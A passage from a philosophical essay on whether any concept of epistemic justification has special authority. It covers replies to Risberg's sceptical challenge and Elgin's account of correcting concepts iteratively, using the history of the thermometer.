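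Another reply is that some standards are part of being an agent. If every agent has beliefs, and beliefs by their nature aim at knowledge, then the concept of knowledge might have special authority for us. Risberg answers that we can imagine beings very like agents whose belief-like states have a slightly different aim. We would then need to explain why being an agent is better than being one of them.

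Other philosophers look for practical authority. Clarke-Doane, for example, thinks that we settle what to believe by making up our minds, not by discovering another fact. Risberg objects that people can't usually believe things at will. Even if they could, a demon might threaten great harm unless someone believed that there is life on the moon. That person would have a strong reason to believe it, but the claim would be no more plausible.

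In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz (2025) bases a concept's authority on the needs of the people who use it. The concepts people have determine what they treat as a reason for what, so he asks what "reasons for reasons" they have, meaning reasons to use those concepts. He focuses on concepts such as chastity and blasphemy, which describe things and also guide action. "Justified" is less descriptive, but it too affects what people treat as a good reason. On this view, concepts A and G could both have authority, since people need to choose informants as well as decide what to believe.

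Needs are a better basis for a ranking than preferences, because people can be wrong about what they need. The researchers may like the lenient concept and later find that its extra errors ruin their experiments. But not all needs are epistemic. Frightened soldiers might need a concept that lets them count their trust in a bad commander as justified, but that wouldn't make it a good concept for finding things out. To rank concepts for inquiry, we would have to consider only people's needs as inquirers. Risberg could then ask what is so special about inquiry as we understand it.

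The remaining possibility is that, once we know how well each concept serves each purpose, there is no further fact about which concept is most important. Risberg thinks this would be a victory for the sceptic, because Norma wanted to be able to say that it doesn't matter if her belief fails to meet the demanding concept of justification.

This may be a loss for Norma, but it matters less to most inquirers. Under the demanding concept, no belief about the world around us is justified, so the concept can't help a doctor choose between two explanations of a patient's symptoms. That is a good reason not to use it in medicine. Risberg would reply that this reason depends on what doctors happen to care about. That is true, but a reformer who recommends a concept for a stated purpose is not claiming that everyone must share that purpose.

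### Correcting concepts in rounds

A reformer must still show that her concept serves its purpose, which raises the problem of circularity again. Roderick Chisholm thought such circles were inescapable. To tell which appearances are true, we need a good method, but to know that a method is good, we must already know which appearances are true. He concluded that we can only beg the question. In *Iterative Explication*, Elgin replies that Chisholm treats methods and judgements as fixed, although inquirers can use each to correct the other.

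Her main example is the invention of the thermometer, which she takes from a history by Hasok Chang. In simplified form, it went like this:

1. Investigators collected cases that nearly everyone called hot or cold, and set aside the disputed ones.
2. They built a tube of liquid that rose when heated, and checked that it agreed with most of the clear cases.
3. They used this device to settle some of the disputed cases.
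4. They used the larger set of clear cases to build and test a more sensitive device, which settled more disputes.

They never tested the device only against cases they had settled using that same device. Elgin therefore compares the process to a spiral rather than a circle.

People could correct a concept of justification in a similar way. Suppose they check many conclusions that rest on long chains of inference, find that most are false, and stop counting such conclusions as justified. They can then apply this stricter concept to their other results, including those that rest on long chains they had never questioned. They have used some ordinary standards, such as trusting what they see and count, to find a fault in another. The comparison with a ruler is misleading here because a ruler has only one scale, while the ordinary concept involves many standards that people can check against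 one another.

Elgin also gives requirements for a test of whether a revision is an improvement. People should be able to carry out the test, get the same result when they repeat it, and agree with each other on the result. The results should also be plausible given what they already accept. These requirements are sensible but not very demanding. In the community with the elders, everyone can ask the elders which concept is better, get the same answer each time, and find it plausible.

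A source of correction that the elders don't control could help this community. If the elders keep predicting good harvests and the harvests keep failing, people who also trust their own eyes have a reason to revise their concept of justification. But if people believe that a harvest has failed only when the elders say so, repeating the process won't help. Elgin accepts that the process can fail completely or get stuck. It also can't rule out the deception that Vicki suffers in her vat, because she could go through every round carefully and all her checks might seem to succeed.

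People's aims can also change along the way. Elgin describes how John Locke tried to work out what makes someone the same person over time. He considered sameness of body, soul and living organism, and found problems with each. He settled on continuity of consciousness, and by then it was clear that he wanted a concept for assigning praise and blame. Researchers might likewise care at first only about how many truths they discover, then give errors more weight after a few mistakes have wasted years of work.

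But experience may not lead everyone to give errors the same weight. Suppose one group of researchers treats an error as being as bad as a true belief is good, and another treats it as five times as bad. Even if both groups corrected every mistake they found in their methods and records, the first would still prefer the lenient concept, by 56 to 48, and the second would prefer the strict one, by 24 to 8. Each group could have good evidence that its concept serves its own aims better than the concept it started with, but that evidence alone would not show that the other group had given errors the wrong weight.
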